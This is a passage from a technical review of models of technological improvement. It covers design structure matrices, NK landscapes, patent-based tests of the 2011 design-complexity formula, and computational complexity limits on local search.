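Interaction is also simpler in the 2011 model. In an NK landscape, whether a new chain helps depends on which derailleur the bicycle has, and refitting the old chain restores the old performance. In the 2011 model, new costs come from the same distribution whatever the rest of the product is like. Two components interact only in that an attempt changes both their costs, so the searcher has to accept or reject the changes together.

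The NK model's K and the connectivity d also count influences in opposite directions. K is the number of other components that influence a given component, while d is the number of components that a given component influences, including itself. Since every influence has a source and a target, the average d is K + 1 if each component receives K influences from others. Individual components can still vary widely in d.

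This difference can reverse the ranking of designs. In a simplified version of Rivkin and Siggelkow's centralised pattern, three of 12 components affect all the others and the remaining nine affect only themselves. The NK model of this design, with two versions per component, has at most eight local peaks. In the 2011 model, any attempt to improve one of the three central components changes all 12 costs at once, so d* is 12. With γ = 1, the progress ratio is 94%.

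Reversing all the influences gives the dependent pattern, which had by far the most local peaks in Rivkin and Siggelkow's comparison. In this simplified version, each component affects at most four components, counting itself. The design complexity is 4, and the progress ratio is a much better 84%.

The results don't strictly contradict each other, because counting local peaks shows where a search may end, while d* describes how quickly a design improves in a search that never ends. But they lead to different design advice. In the NK model, letting a few early choices set the conditions for the rest makes a good design easier to find. In the 2011 model, those choices become bottlenecks, since revising one means redoing everything that depends on it. A product built around a few central choices may well improve easily until those choices need to change.

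### Assumptions behind the formula

McNerney and colleagues assume that attempts are random and not informed by past attempts or existing knowledge of the technology. They note that basing attempts on the current design could alter the model's predictions.

As with a single component, improvement never slows if each affected component's new cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its current cost. The sum of the new costs is then equally likely to be lower or higher than the old sum, however many components the change affects. The power law disappears, and so does the rule that higher connectivity lowers its exponent. The formula for α therefore requires both interactions between components and, as in Muth's model, proposals that do not improve as the design improves.

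Real innovations must also leave the product working, a condition the cost draws omit. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* makes this point about forecasting the effects of innovations that change several components at once. It suggests combining a DSM with engineering knowledge, whereas the 2011 model uses the DSM with random costs.

The DSM also stays fixed in the model, although engineers often improve a product by changing which components interact. If a redesign lowers d* from 3 to 2 while γ stays at 1, a tenfold increase in attempts eventually lowers cost 3.2-fold instead of 2.2-fold. McNerney and colleagues suggest looking for such changes by calculating d* from a historical sequence of DSMs and comparing it with the improvement exponent in each period. Koen Frenken, the economist whose work on dividing products into modules was discussed in the previous section,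 told MIT News that firms and governments should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

The value of d* also depends on how finely the engineers divide the product. A DSM of a car might have one row for the whole electrical system or one for each of its parts, and the two tables would generally give different values of d*. Suppose a module consists of three parts, each of which affects the other two, and γ = 1 for each part. The module has d* = 3 if the parts are listed separately. It has d* = 1 if it is listed as one component, but its difficulty exponent γ is then 3, because very cheap versions are rarer for the whole module than for a single part. The product γd* is 3 in both tables, so the predicted rate is the same. Comparing d* across products without knowing γ can therefore mislead a researcher.

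The lack of a measure for γ also limits predictions for a single product, because d* alone doesn't determine how fast the product will improve. According to McNerney and colleagues, γ reflects both the inherent difficulty of the problem and the collective effectiveness of the inventors. A measured exponent of 1/3 could mean that γ is 1 and d* is 3, that γ is 3 and d* is 1, or that γ is 1/2 and d* is 6, and a single product's cost record isn't enough to tell which.

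Comparisons between products are more promising. If γ is the same for a set of products, or if its variations average out, α should be inversely proportional to d*, and the constant of proportionality would give an estimate of γ. Trancik told MIT News that the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as alternative designs for solar cells. When the components are similar, differences in γ are less likely to explain why the technologies improve at different rates. Basnet and Magee later looked for the predicted relation across a much wider range of technologies, where the assumption about γ is harder to defend.

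## Tests against patents and cost records, 2001 to 2026

Firms rarely record failed attempts or publish their design structure matrices, so most tests of these models rely on patents. Patent records cover many decades of inventions and often describe the problems the inventors had to solve. Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on, and researchers use the number of citations a patent receives as a rough measure of the invention's usefulness.

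### Interdependence measured from patent classes

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson applied the NK model to patent data in *Technology as a complex adaptive system* (2001). Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing use the same measure of interdependence in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* (2016), and call the 2001 paper the first attempt in innovation research to study such complexity beyond simulations.

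The United States patent office files each invention under one or more subclasses. Fleming and Sorenson treated these subclasses as the invention's components and used earlier patents to infer how strongly they interact. If inventors have combined a subclass with many others, it probably fits easily into new designs. If they have kept using it with the same few partners, its interactions are probably harder to manage. The ease of recombination of subclass j is

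E_j = (number of subclasses that have appeared with j) / (number of earlier patents in j),

and the interdependence of a patent is one divided by the average E of its subclasses.

Suppose a patent combines two subclasses. One has appeared in 100 earlier patents alongside 50 different subclasses, so its E is 0.5. The other has appeared in 200 patents alongside only 20 subclasses, so its E is 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the patent's interdependence is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If both subclasses had an E of 0.5, the patent's interdependence would be 2.

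According to Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, Fleming and Sorenson found that an intermediate level of interdependence was best for improving technologies. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations of the NK model, walks likewise ended highest at an intermediate K, about 2 to 4. In practice, designers often make parts independent by fixing the connections between them in advance, which rules out some good designs.

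In *The dangers of modularity*, a short note for managers, Fleming and Sorenson (2001) reported that breakthroughs, by contrast, were more likely to come from interdependent parts than from modular ones. Both findings can be true if interactions between parts widen the range of outcomes, so that the typical invention is worse but a few are very good. Interactions also raise the highest peak of an NK landscape but make it harder to reach.

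The measure depends on the age and size of a subclass. A new subclass with ten patents and 20 partners has an E of 2. After 1,000 patents, it would need 2,000 partners to keep that value, and inventors would run out of sensible partners long before reaching that number. Old, crowded subclasses therefore tend to look interdependent even if their components are easy to combine. Inventors may also have left a combination untried because nobody wanted it. And if a patent has only one subclass, the measure can't capture interactions within it, so Fleming and Sorenson had to treat such patents separately.

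Patents in some fields receive more citations than patents in others, which Fleming and Sorenson corrected for by using the average for each patent's classes. A citation count also describes the influence of one invention, while the models predict how a product's performance changes over many attempts, and this mismatch is harder to correct. The inverted U is evidence about how good designs become at different levels of interaction, and has little bearing on how quickly improvement slows.

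Later studies of the same kind disagree. Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, described the results of earlier tests of particular NK predictions as mixed and compared the full set of predictions with patent data. The fit was imperfect but better than researchers had thought. Ganco warned that the model may not apply everywhere and that the patent measures may be useful only in some settings.

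Monroe (2023), in the dissertation *The Roots of Invention*, examined entire fields of technology and found that invention rates rise as knowledge becomes more interdependent, contrary to previous findings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2011 formula, because a field can produce many inventions that each bring little improvement. Higher invention rates could also cause the interdependence, if new inventions create more connections among a field's ideas.

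### From attempts to yearly rates

Testing the 2011 formula requires a measure of improvement instead of influence. The most widely available measure is the yearly rate at which performance rises, but the formula uses the number of attempts, not years. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) connected yearly rates to attempts with a theory of where new attempts come from.

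Their unit is the technological domain, a group of products that use the same body of knowledge for the same purpose. Batteries and flywheels both store energy, for example, but they are separate domains because they rely on different science. The theory gives each domain's yearly rate of improvement as

yearly rate = A · (1/d) · g,

where g is the growth rate of a worldwide pool of operating ideas, d is the average number of components that a change affects, and A is a scaling factor.

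An operating idea is a way of using some natural effect. For example, light reflects completely inside a dense material if it strikes the surface at a shallow enough angle. Using this effect to send light along a glass fibre is an operating idea. Inventors have used it in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprinting, so in the theory, every idea is available to every domain.

New ideas come from combining old ones. In the basic simulation, each idea takes part in one attempted combination a year on average, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Since each combination uses two ideas, the pool grows by 12.5% a year, which corresponds to a continuous rate g of 11.8%. If no combination may use the same basic idea twice, the possible combinations eventually run out. Ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 combinations, and 20 allow about a million. Scientific discoveries then have to supply new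 basic ideas for the pool to keep growing. In simulations that began with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the pool repeatedly stagnated, and g fell to between 4 and 5.5%.

The number of ideas also determines the number of attempts, because a designer in each domain tries to build each new idea into the product. Following the 2011 model, Basnet and Magee assume that interactions reduce the benefit, so performance is proportional to the number of ideas raised to the power A/d. If the number of ideas grows as e^(gt), performance grows as e^(Agt/d). This is the same combination of a power law and exponential growth that Sahal had used for production.

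With A = 1, d = 2 and g = 11.8%, performance rises as the square root of the number of ideas. Performance doubles when the pool of ideas quadruples, which takes about 12 years. The next doubling also takes about 12 years but requires four times as many new ideas as the previous one. The domain improves by a steady 5.9% a year while the average idea contributes less and less.

The scaling factor, A, describes how strongly a product's performance depends on its dimensions. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost roughly with its surface area, so capacity per dollar is proportional to its length, and A is 1. On a computer chip, smaller features work faster and leave room for more transistors. Computations per second in a given volume therefore rise as the inverse cube of the feature size. A is 3, so making the features 10% smaller raises performance by 37%.

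Basnet and Magee consider values of d from 1 to about 6 reasonable, and they put A for chips at three to four times its value for products such as combustion engines. With g = 11.8%, the theory then gives these yearly rates:

| Scaling factor | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| A = 3 | 35% | 18% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| A = 4 | 47% | 24% | 16% | 7.9% |

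The highest rate the theory predicts is 24 times the lowest. Measured rates range from 3 to 65%, a factor of about 22, so the theory can produce enough variation. But to match the rates themselves, g, the growth rate of operating ideas, must be about 17% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of patenting. The number of patents granted each year to domestic inventors in the United States grew by only about 4.5% a year between 1985 and 2019. If operating ideas grew at that rate, no domain in the table would improve by more than 18% a year. Many operating ideas are trade secrets or small design tricks that never appear in patents, but those would have to multiply much faster than patents to explain the measured rates.

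### Weak points in the theory

One step in the derivation of the factor 1/d is questionable. Basnet and Magee start from the 2011 equation for cost, convert it into one for performance, and then replace performance with the number of ideas successfully built into the product. In the 2011 model, performance and the number of successful ideas are very different quantities. For the ten-component product in the previous section, going from a thousand attempts to a million cuts cost by a factor of 32 with only about 50 more successes. The factor 1/d therefore applies to performance itself, and multiplying it by a separate scaling factor is a further assumption.

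The theory also uses the average connectivity instead of the design complexity d*, and it leaves out the difficulty exponent γ. The average can mislead when interactions are uneven. In the earlier example of three components with connectivities of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 but the bottleneck gives a d* of 3, so using the average would overstate the rate of improvement by half.

Constant yearly rates of improvement depend on growing effort. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that the growth of ideas would stall if the number of attempts stopped rising. They support the assumption of growing effort by citing the roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and graduate engineers, and they suggest a more rigorous test.

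Because all domains share one pool, extra effort in a single domain doesn't speed up its improvement. Christopher Benson and Magee had found that a domain's rate of improvement was not correlated with its number of patents or its rate of patenting, and they compared the pool to a rising sea that lifts every domain. The wartime production data only partly fit this explanation, since Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in cost to experience with the particular product.

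Two of the theory's predictions have some independent support. If all randomness comes from the shared pool, yearly fluctuations should be larger in domains that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond found such a pattern in 2016, though they noted possible limitations in their data. The theory also predicts that rates rise with the scaling factor. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, while their scaling factor is three to four times as large. A difference in interactions would have to account for the remaining factor of about two. Basnet and Magee concede that comparing two domains isn't a rigorous test and suggest using at least ten.

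### Counting words in 27 domains

In 2017, Basnet and Magee ran a larger test of the prediction about interactions. They used performance data for 1976 to 2013 to get improvement rates for 27 domains, and compared these rates with a measure of interactions taken from the text of each domain's patents.

Two researchers, one of them the lead author, began by reading 60 patents from five domains: batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners. They marked passages in which improving one function harmed another, components constrained each other, or a component had unwanted side effects. They listed 30 words that often appeared in such passages and tried them on 430 more patents. Most of the words were too rare or too specific to one field. "Corrosion", for instance, indicates an interaction in a battery but isn't useful in many other domains.

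Eight words remained. The table gives the share of their uses that described an interaction, averaged over the five domains.

| Word | Uses describing an interaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| overcome | 98% | kept |
| parasitic | 97% | dropped, because 12 of the 27 domains never used it |
| undesirable | 94% | kept |
| prevent | 83% | kept |
| disadvantage | 81% | kept |
| requirement | 75% | kept |
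| failure | 72% | kept |
| problem | 58% | dropped, because it often meant an opportunity to improve |

For each domain, Basnet and Magee selected the 100 most-cited relevant patents and counted the six words in their titles, abstracts, background sections and summaries. They divided each count by the total number of words. Aircraft ranked highest, followed by electric power transmission, flywheels, electrical telecommunications and milling machines. CT scanners, superconductors, MRI scanners and one kind of 3D printing ranked lowest. Basnet and Magee excluded genome sequencing because the many chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

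The theory predicts that a domain's rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d. If the word count is proportional to d, the rate should rise with the reciprocal of the count. The correlation between the two was +0.56 (p = 0.002), so the reciprocal accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates.

The correlation is based on only 27 domains, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.77. Basnet and Magee also drew 20 random groups of 14 domains and found correlations from 0.41 to 0.81, with an average of 0.59. One or two unusual domains are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. However, the groups aren't independent tests, because any two share about seven domains on average, and an error affecting all the domains would affect every group.

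### Whether "prevent" and "failure" indicate interactions

Some uses of the words Basnet and Magee chose clearly describe interactions between components. In one patent, a capacitor needs a tight seal to prevent its liquid from leaking onto nearby electronic parts and damaging them, so changing the liquid or the seal would affect other components. The selection was also reasonably fair, since Basnet and Magee chose the words by frequency, breadth of use and meaning, and not by how well they predicted improvement.

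The percentages in the table are probably optimistic, because they come from the same 60 patents where the researchers found the words. They also cover only five of the 27 domains. If milling machine patents use "prevent" mainly to describe safety guards, the count would exaggerate the interactions in milling machines.

Even a correct reading of every passage wouldn't give the number of affected components. A patent that describes one conflict five times has the same count as one that describes five conflicts once each. A doubled word count could mean that d rose from 2 to 4, or only from 2 to 2.5.

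The count of these words may reflect other differences that slow improvement. Inventors have more reason to write about failure when failure is dangerous, as in aircraft, and dangerous products need lengthy testing whether or not their components interact. Slow improvement could itself raise the count, because inventors keep describing problems that nobody has solved.

There is a physical reason to expect interactions to differ between domains roughly as the counts suggest. The engineer Daniel Whitney compared computer chips, which process information at very low power, with machines that transmit large amounts of power. A machine works efficiently only if the part that supplies power matches the part that receives it, so changing one affects the other. Chip designers can mismatch neighbouring elements so that they hardly affect each other. High power also creates more heat and other side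 effects. Weight limits force machine designers to give one part several functions.

Whitney's comparison also reveals a problem for the statistical test. Chips have weak interactions, and they also gain unusually much from being made smaller. If other information technologies share both advantages, part of the correlation between weak interactions and faster improvement is due to scaling. For example, if the reciprocal word count had a correlation of 0.5 with the scaling factor, and the scaling factor had a correlation of 0.6 with the improvement rate, controlling for scaling would reduce the correlation between the reciprocal word count and the improvement rate from 0.56 to 0.38. Basnet and Magee name scaling as a likely source of the unexplained variation but did not measure it across the 27 domains.

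They also conclude that the result supports the predicted form of the relation, in which the rate is proportional to 1/d. The evidence for this is weaker, because a correlation shows only that the points lie near a rising line, while proportionality requires that line to pass through zero. A correlation based only on the rank order of the domains was slightly higher, at 0.63, and it would have been the same if the rate fell with the square root of the word count, or with its square. The test therefore gives much better support for the ordering, in which technologies with more interactions tend to improve more slowly, than for a particular formula.

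### Better predictions from citations

Citations predict improvement rates more accurately than the six words do. Benson and Magee found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's rate of improvement and the average number of citations its patents receive in their first three years. That accounts for about 58% of the variation, nearly twice as much as the six words do.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used a related measure, the average centrality of a domain's patents in the network of citations. Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Magee had earlier tested it on technologies with known improvement rates. Singh and colleagues divided 97% of United States patents into domains and estimated an improvement rate for each. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a kind of network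 management software. Most of the fastest-improving domains are based on software, and the number of patents in a domain has little effect on its estimated rate.

The highest estimate is about three and a half times the highest rate in the 27-domain dataset, so it depends on extrapolating the statistical relation far beyond the measured cases. Changes in how firms file patents can also affect such estimates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) made separate estimates from patents up to 2005 and up to 2013 because patenting practices had changed in between.

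These methods are useful for forecasting, but they don't test whether interactions slow improvement. Basnet and Magee point out that the methods rely on features of the inventions a field has already produced. A field may receive citations quickly because it is improving quickly, whatever the reason for the improvement. The software domains at the top of the list may have few interactions, or they may allow cheap and frequent attempts.

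### Costs of individual components

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt sorted energy technologies by design complexity and by how much each installation must be customised. Solar modules are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and must be extensively adapted to their sites. Solar module costs have fallen faster than nuclear costs, as the 2011 model predicts, but customisation could also explain the difference, because builders have less chance to reuse what they have learned when the design changes at every site.

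Jessika Trancik's group at MIT has broken down the cost changes of both technologies. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Goksin Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that higher efficiency was the largest contributor between 1980 and 2012, accounting for almost a quarter of the decline. A more efficient module produces more power from the same glass, frame and labour, so raising efficiency lowers the cost per watt of all of them. The 2011 model has no such helpful interactions, because each affected component receives a random new cost.

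Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020) that later American nuclear plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the standardised reactor equipment, such as labour supervision. In the 2011 model, cost can stay flat for a long time but can never rise, because the searcher rejects every change that makes the product more expensive. Even a very high d* would therefore not reproduce the nuclear record. These studies explain cost changes through engineering variables and don't compare d* with a measured improvement exponent.

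### Measuring interactions directly

Basnet and Magee considered measuring d* with real DSMs, the natural method, but found only one for a domain whose improvement rate was known. Making new ones would have required interviewing many engineers in each domain, and reconstructing the designs of 30 years ago might have been impossible.

Koh (2023) reports in *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix* that building a design structure matrix for a helicopter required contributions from chief engineers, their deputies and 17 senior engineers. Building one for a digital printing system with 84 components took 140 hours.

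Koh's alternative is a program that builds the table from technical documents. It asks a language model to list a product's main components. For each pair of components, it retrieves relevant passages and asks the model whether the two are linked. The program built a table for a diesel engine in less than four minutes. It reproduced 357 of the 462 entries (77%) in a published table that engineers had made for 22 engine components.

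This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many entries were links. If a quarter of them were, an empty table would agree with the engineers on 75% of the entries. The results also depended heavily on the documents. With one engine handbook, 83% of the links that the program found were symmetrical, as physical contact between parts must be. With another handbook, 55% were, and with YouTube comments, 40%. The number of components ranged from 4 to 15.

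Errors of this size would matter when calculating the improvement exponent. Suppose each of the 22 components actually affects itself and five others, and 23% of the table's entries are wrong, with the same error rate for real and absent links. On average, the table would miss about one of a component's five real links to others and add between three and four false ones, raising the apparent connectivity from 6 to 8.5. With γ = 1, the predicted exponent would fall from 0.17 to 0.12.

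Koh used GPT-3.5, and today's much stronger models would probably be more accurate. A language model could also read manuals from earlier decades, which would help when a product's designers can no longer be interviewed. The definition of a link is a more lasting difficulty. Koh's test concerned physical contact, but two parts can touch without a change in one affecting the cost of the other, and a hot engine part can affect a sensor it doesn't touch.

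Automatically generated DSMs could soon improve on the six-word test, since they might still rank products correctly if they all contain similar errors. Testing the exponent requires more accurate DSMs, because miscounting a bottleneck group by one component noticeably changes the predicted progress ratio. With γ = 1, the formula gives a ratio of 79% for d* = 3 and 84% for d* = 4.

Yearly rates of improvement can't supply the exponent needed for the comparison. A product that improves by 12% a year could have an exponent of 1/3 and attempts that grow by 36% a year, or an exponent of 1 and attempts that grow by 12%. To separate these cases, researchers need the number of attempts as well as the cost. They also need several products with similar values of γ, since a single exponent can't distinguish a high d* from a high γ. None of the studies above combines these measurements, so the value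 1/(γd*) remains untested.

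## Computational limits on fast and parallel search, 1996 to 2026

The 2011 formula describes a searcher who draws new versions at random. A cleverer searcher might do much better, but computational complexity theory sets limits on what any searcher can achieve. The theory studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, N. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N, such as N³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2^N. With 100 components, N³ is a million and 2^N is about 10^30. A computer a million times faster would let an exponential method handle only about 20 more components in the same time.

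### Finding the highest peak

A yes-or-no version of the task is to decide whether any design on a given NK landscape performs better than some target. Anyone can check a proposed design quickly by averaging its N contributions. The class NP consists of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and the class P consists of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, which is the conjecture that P and NP are different.

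Weinberger (1996), in *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, found that the highest peak can be computed efficiently in one version of the NK model, but that finding it is NP-complete in a very similar version that differs in which components interact. Wright, Thompson and Zhang (2000), in *The computational complexity of N-K fitness functions*, showed that the highest peak can be found in polynomial time for any fixed K if components interact only with their neighbours in a row. If any components may interact, the problem is still solvable in polynomial time for K = 1 but is NP-complete for K = 2 and above.

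*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives a construction that shows why two interactions per component are enough to make the highest peak hard to find. Suppose a designer has a list of weighted requirements, each of which can be met in either of two ways, such as "the chain is new or the derailleur is old". Satisfying as much total weight as possible is an NP-hard problem called weighted 2-satisfiability. The construction turns this problem into an NK landscape by adding a helper component for each requirement. The helper contributes the requirement's weight if the design satisfies the requirement, plus one if the helper is in its new version. This contribution depends on the helper and two other components, so K = 2. The original components contribute nothing directly. On the highest peak, every helper is new and the other components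 satisfy as much weight as possible, so a quick way to find that peak would also solve the designer's problem.

### Why a row of neighbours is easy

Dynamic programming solves the easy case by sweeping along the problem and keeping only the best partial solutions. In the bicycle example from the section on the NK model, the three parts form a ring in which each part's contribution depends on the next part. The searcher first assumes that the cluster is new. If the derailleur is old, the cluster and chain together contribute 0.8 with the old chain and 1.1 with the new one, so the searcher records the new chain and 1.1. If the derailleur is new, they contribute 0.5 and 1.8, so the searcher records the new chain and 1.8. Adding the derailleur's own contribution gives 1.5 for the old derailleur and 2.6 for the new one. Repeating the sweep with the old cluster gives at most 1.8. The best total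 is therefore 2.6, an average of 0.87 per part, which is the highest peak.

This saves no work with three components, but in a longer row the searcher needs to remember only the best earlier choices for each setting of the components at the boundary. For general K, the boundary contains K components with 2^K settings, and a ring requires one sweep for each setting of the K components where it begins. The total is about N · 2^(2K+1) sums. For 100 components, that is 3,200 sums when K = 2 and about 210 million when K = 10. When K is close to N, the boundary includes nearly every component and the method is no better than trying every design.

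The same approach works for any pattern of interactions with low pathwidth. Pathwidth is the largest number of decided components that the searcher must remember at once because they interact with undecided ones, when it decides components one by one in the order that keeps this number smallest. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, note that methods of this kind find the highest peak efficiently whenever the pathwidth stays below a fixed limit. The searcher can't get stuck on local peaks because it never climbs. However, it needs the table of contributions for each component, whereas an adaptive walk needs only the performance of the whole product.

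NP-hardness concerns the worst landscapes, and random ones may be much easier. In *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes*, Gao and Culberson proved that, for one random model, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the yes-or-no problem with probability approaching 1 as N grows. For a second random model, they proved that the problem is easy for part of the parameter range, and experiments suggested that it is easy for the rest too. A yes-or-no problem can be easy because the answer is almost always the same, so these results don't show that the highest peak of a typical landscape is easy to find.

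### When even a local peak is out of reach

An adaptive walk soon reaches a local peak on random landscapes, but the climb can be extremely long on a carefully constructed one. The assumption in earlier sections that a walk soon reaches a peak therefore does not always hold.

With three components, for example, suppose that performance rises at every step of the sequence 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001. The first four designs keep the old third component and go through all four settings of the other two. The third component then changes, and the walk goes back through the same four settings in reverse. Adding a fourth component in the same way would double the number of designs visited, so N components allow a walk of 2^N − 1 steps. Klee and Minty published a landscape of this type in 1972. The best design, 001, differs from the first in only one component, so a searcher who happened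 to try that change first would finish in one step.

Always taking the largest gain doesn't prevent such detours. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a landscape that Kaznatcheev published the same year, in which each additional pair of components slightly more than doubles the number of steps. With 100 components, the searcher needs 2^51 − 2 steps, or more than two quadrillion, to reach a peak that differs from the starting design in only two components. An uphill path of two steps exists, but the searcher misses it because other changes offer larger immediate gains.

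Kaznatcheev had already proved a stronger result in 2013, without relying on any conjecture. For K = 2, there are landscapes and starting designs from which every adaptive walk, whatever rule it uses to choose among improvements, takes at least 2^(cN) steps, where c is a positive constant.

This theorem does not apply to a searcher who makes long jumps, recombines designs or studies the tables, but a conjecture suggests that on some landscapes that searcher would also be unable to find a local peak quickly. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS, for polynomial local search, in 1988. It contains the problems of finding a local peak when there are quick ways to produce a first design, measure any design, and find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak on NK landscapes with K ≥ 2 is PLS-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time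 method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe the conjecture that no such method exists.

This belief is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, local peaks would be easy to find too. Both conjectures still appear as assumptions in recent work. In January 2026, Kaznatcheev and Volgering wrote that most researchers consider a polynomial-time method for all of PLS unlikely. In May, Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, still only expected that no efficient method finds local peaks in general.

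### How few interactions make a climb long

Researchers have recently looked for the simplest products on which a climb can take exponentially long. Cohen and colleagues collected the known results for the worst landscape with each pattern of interactions. The table gives the number of steps for a product with N components, each of which has two versions.

| Pattern of interactions | Longest walk | Walk that always takes the largest gain | Shortest walk |
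|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | N | N |
| Star: one central component interacts with all the others | proportional to N² | 2(N−1) | N |
| Tree: no closed loops | N(N+1)/2 | proportional to N² | N |
| Treedepth of at most 3 | exponential | at least proportional to N² | at most 3N−1 |
| Pathwidth of at most 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth of at most 3 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

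Treedepth is the fewest rounds needed to delete every component when each round removes one component from every connected group. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example with a treedepth of 3, in which many triangles of interacting components share one central component. With 101 components, the longest walk takes about 336 million steps, while another walk from the same start takes at most 302.

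A searcher may therefore gain far more from choosing improvements well than from testing them faster, but the largest available gain isn't always the best choice. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, studied landscapes whose components can be ordered so that the better version of each is fixed once all those before it are right. A searcher who tries random changes and keeps the improvements needs at most about N² attempts on average to get all N components right. Until the search is finished, at least one wrong component has all its predecessors right. The searcher picks it with a probability of at least 1/N, and once corrected, it stays correct. A searcher who always takes the largest gain can need exponentially many steps on the same landscapes, because they keep perfecting later components that they must redo whenever an earlier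 one changes.

The last row of the table comes from Kaznatcheev and Volgering, who connected groups of eight components in a chain. From one starting design, the length of every adaptive walk grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added group. Dynamic programming finds the landscape's highest peak in a number of steps proportional to the length of the chain, but only because it uses the tables that define the landscape, which the climber doesn't have.

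These long climbs require effects of very different sizes. In the example with 101 components, the weights in the last of its 25 groups are 11^24 (about 10^25) times as large as those in the first. A firm that can't measure the smallest gains has a much shorter climb. If performance ranges from 0 to 1 and the firm accepts only gains of at least 0.0001, it can make at most 10,000 successful changes before it reaches a design that no single change measurably improves.

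Kaznatcheev nevertheless thinks that long climbs matter in nature. Populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a constant environment were still improving after 50,000 generations, and according to the Oxford summary, landscapes with long climbs can produce gains that fade slowly as a power law. If products had such landscapes, adaptive walks might last longer than they do in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations. But slow, continuing improvement is weak evidence for a maze-like landscape, because the bacteria could instead be moving between local peaks, as Kaznatcheev concedes, and Muth's random draws also produce a power law.

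### Changing many components at once

A searcher with many workers or processors will want to test and adopt many changes at once to save time. Macready, Siapas and Kauffman (1995), in *Criticality and Parallelism in Combinatorial Optimization*, studied this approach on the travelling salesman problem and on generalised spin glasses, which are models of magnets with random interactions. As they made the search more parallel, the solutions first improved and then became sharply worse, until they were no better than those from random search. They analysed this abrupt change as a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

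The trouble arises because each worker tests a change assuming that everything else stays the same. Roli and Blum (2001) made this assumption explicit in experiments on MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many requirements in a list as possible. They divided the variables into subsets and searched them in parallel, with each search treating the other subsets as fixed. An intermediate level of parallelism again gave the best results. Roli (2002), in *Criticality and Parallelism in Structured SAT Instances*, also found an optimal level of parallelism on problems with a regular structure.

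The bicycle shows both the harm and the benefit of changing several parts at once. Suppose that three teams start from design 010, which has a performance of 0.33, and each changes one part. On its own, the cluster team's change would raise performance by 0.17, the chain team's by 0.27 and the derailleur team's by 0.10. Together, the changes lead to 101, with a performance of only 0.43 rather than the 0.87 they would give if the gains added up, because each change spoils the conditions under which the others were improvements. But a few mistaken changes can also carry a search away from a poor peak. From 101, only a new chain helps, and it leads to the best bicycle, whereas a single searcher who took the largest gain at 010 would have stopped at the local peak 000, with a performance of 0.60.

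On a larger product, the mistakes accumulate. When a worker changes one component, the prediction for each affected contribution holds only if the K other components it depends on stay the same. If a share p of all components changes at once, the chance that those K stay the same is about (1−p)^K. For K = 4, this is 96% when 1% of the components change, 66% when 10% change and 6% when half change. In the last case, almost every affected contribution is effectively a new random draw, so each round destroys most of what the previous rounds achieved. Without interactions (K = 0), all the predictions hold, so a fully parallel search would reach the peak in a single round.

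Testing the combined design before adopting it would prevent losses, but then the search makes long jumps, which rarely succeed from a good design. Workers can also test many changes in parallel and adopt only the best, though a design has only N neighbours to test. A better method is to adopt several changes at once only if no two affect the same contribution. If K = 4 and each component influences exactly four others, a change conflicts with at most 20 others. A product with 10,000 components therefore always has at least 477 that workers can change at once without altering the predicted effect of any of the changes. The number of changes workers can safely make at once grows with the number of components and falls as interactions increase.

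### Searching with a map of the interactions

Knowing which components interact also reduces the computation needed for each step. Darrell Whitley and other computer scientists have used this on k-bounded problems, in which each contribution depends on at most k components. The searcher calculates once how much each single-component change would gain and stores the results. After a change, it updates only the scores of components that share a contribution with the changed one. In the example with K = 4, that is at most 21 scores, whether the product has 100 components or a million. The searcher can also tell immediately from the stored scores when it has reached a local peak, whereas Chanda's search program has to try all N neighbours without success before it can stop.

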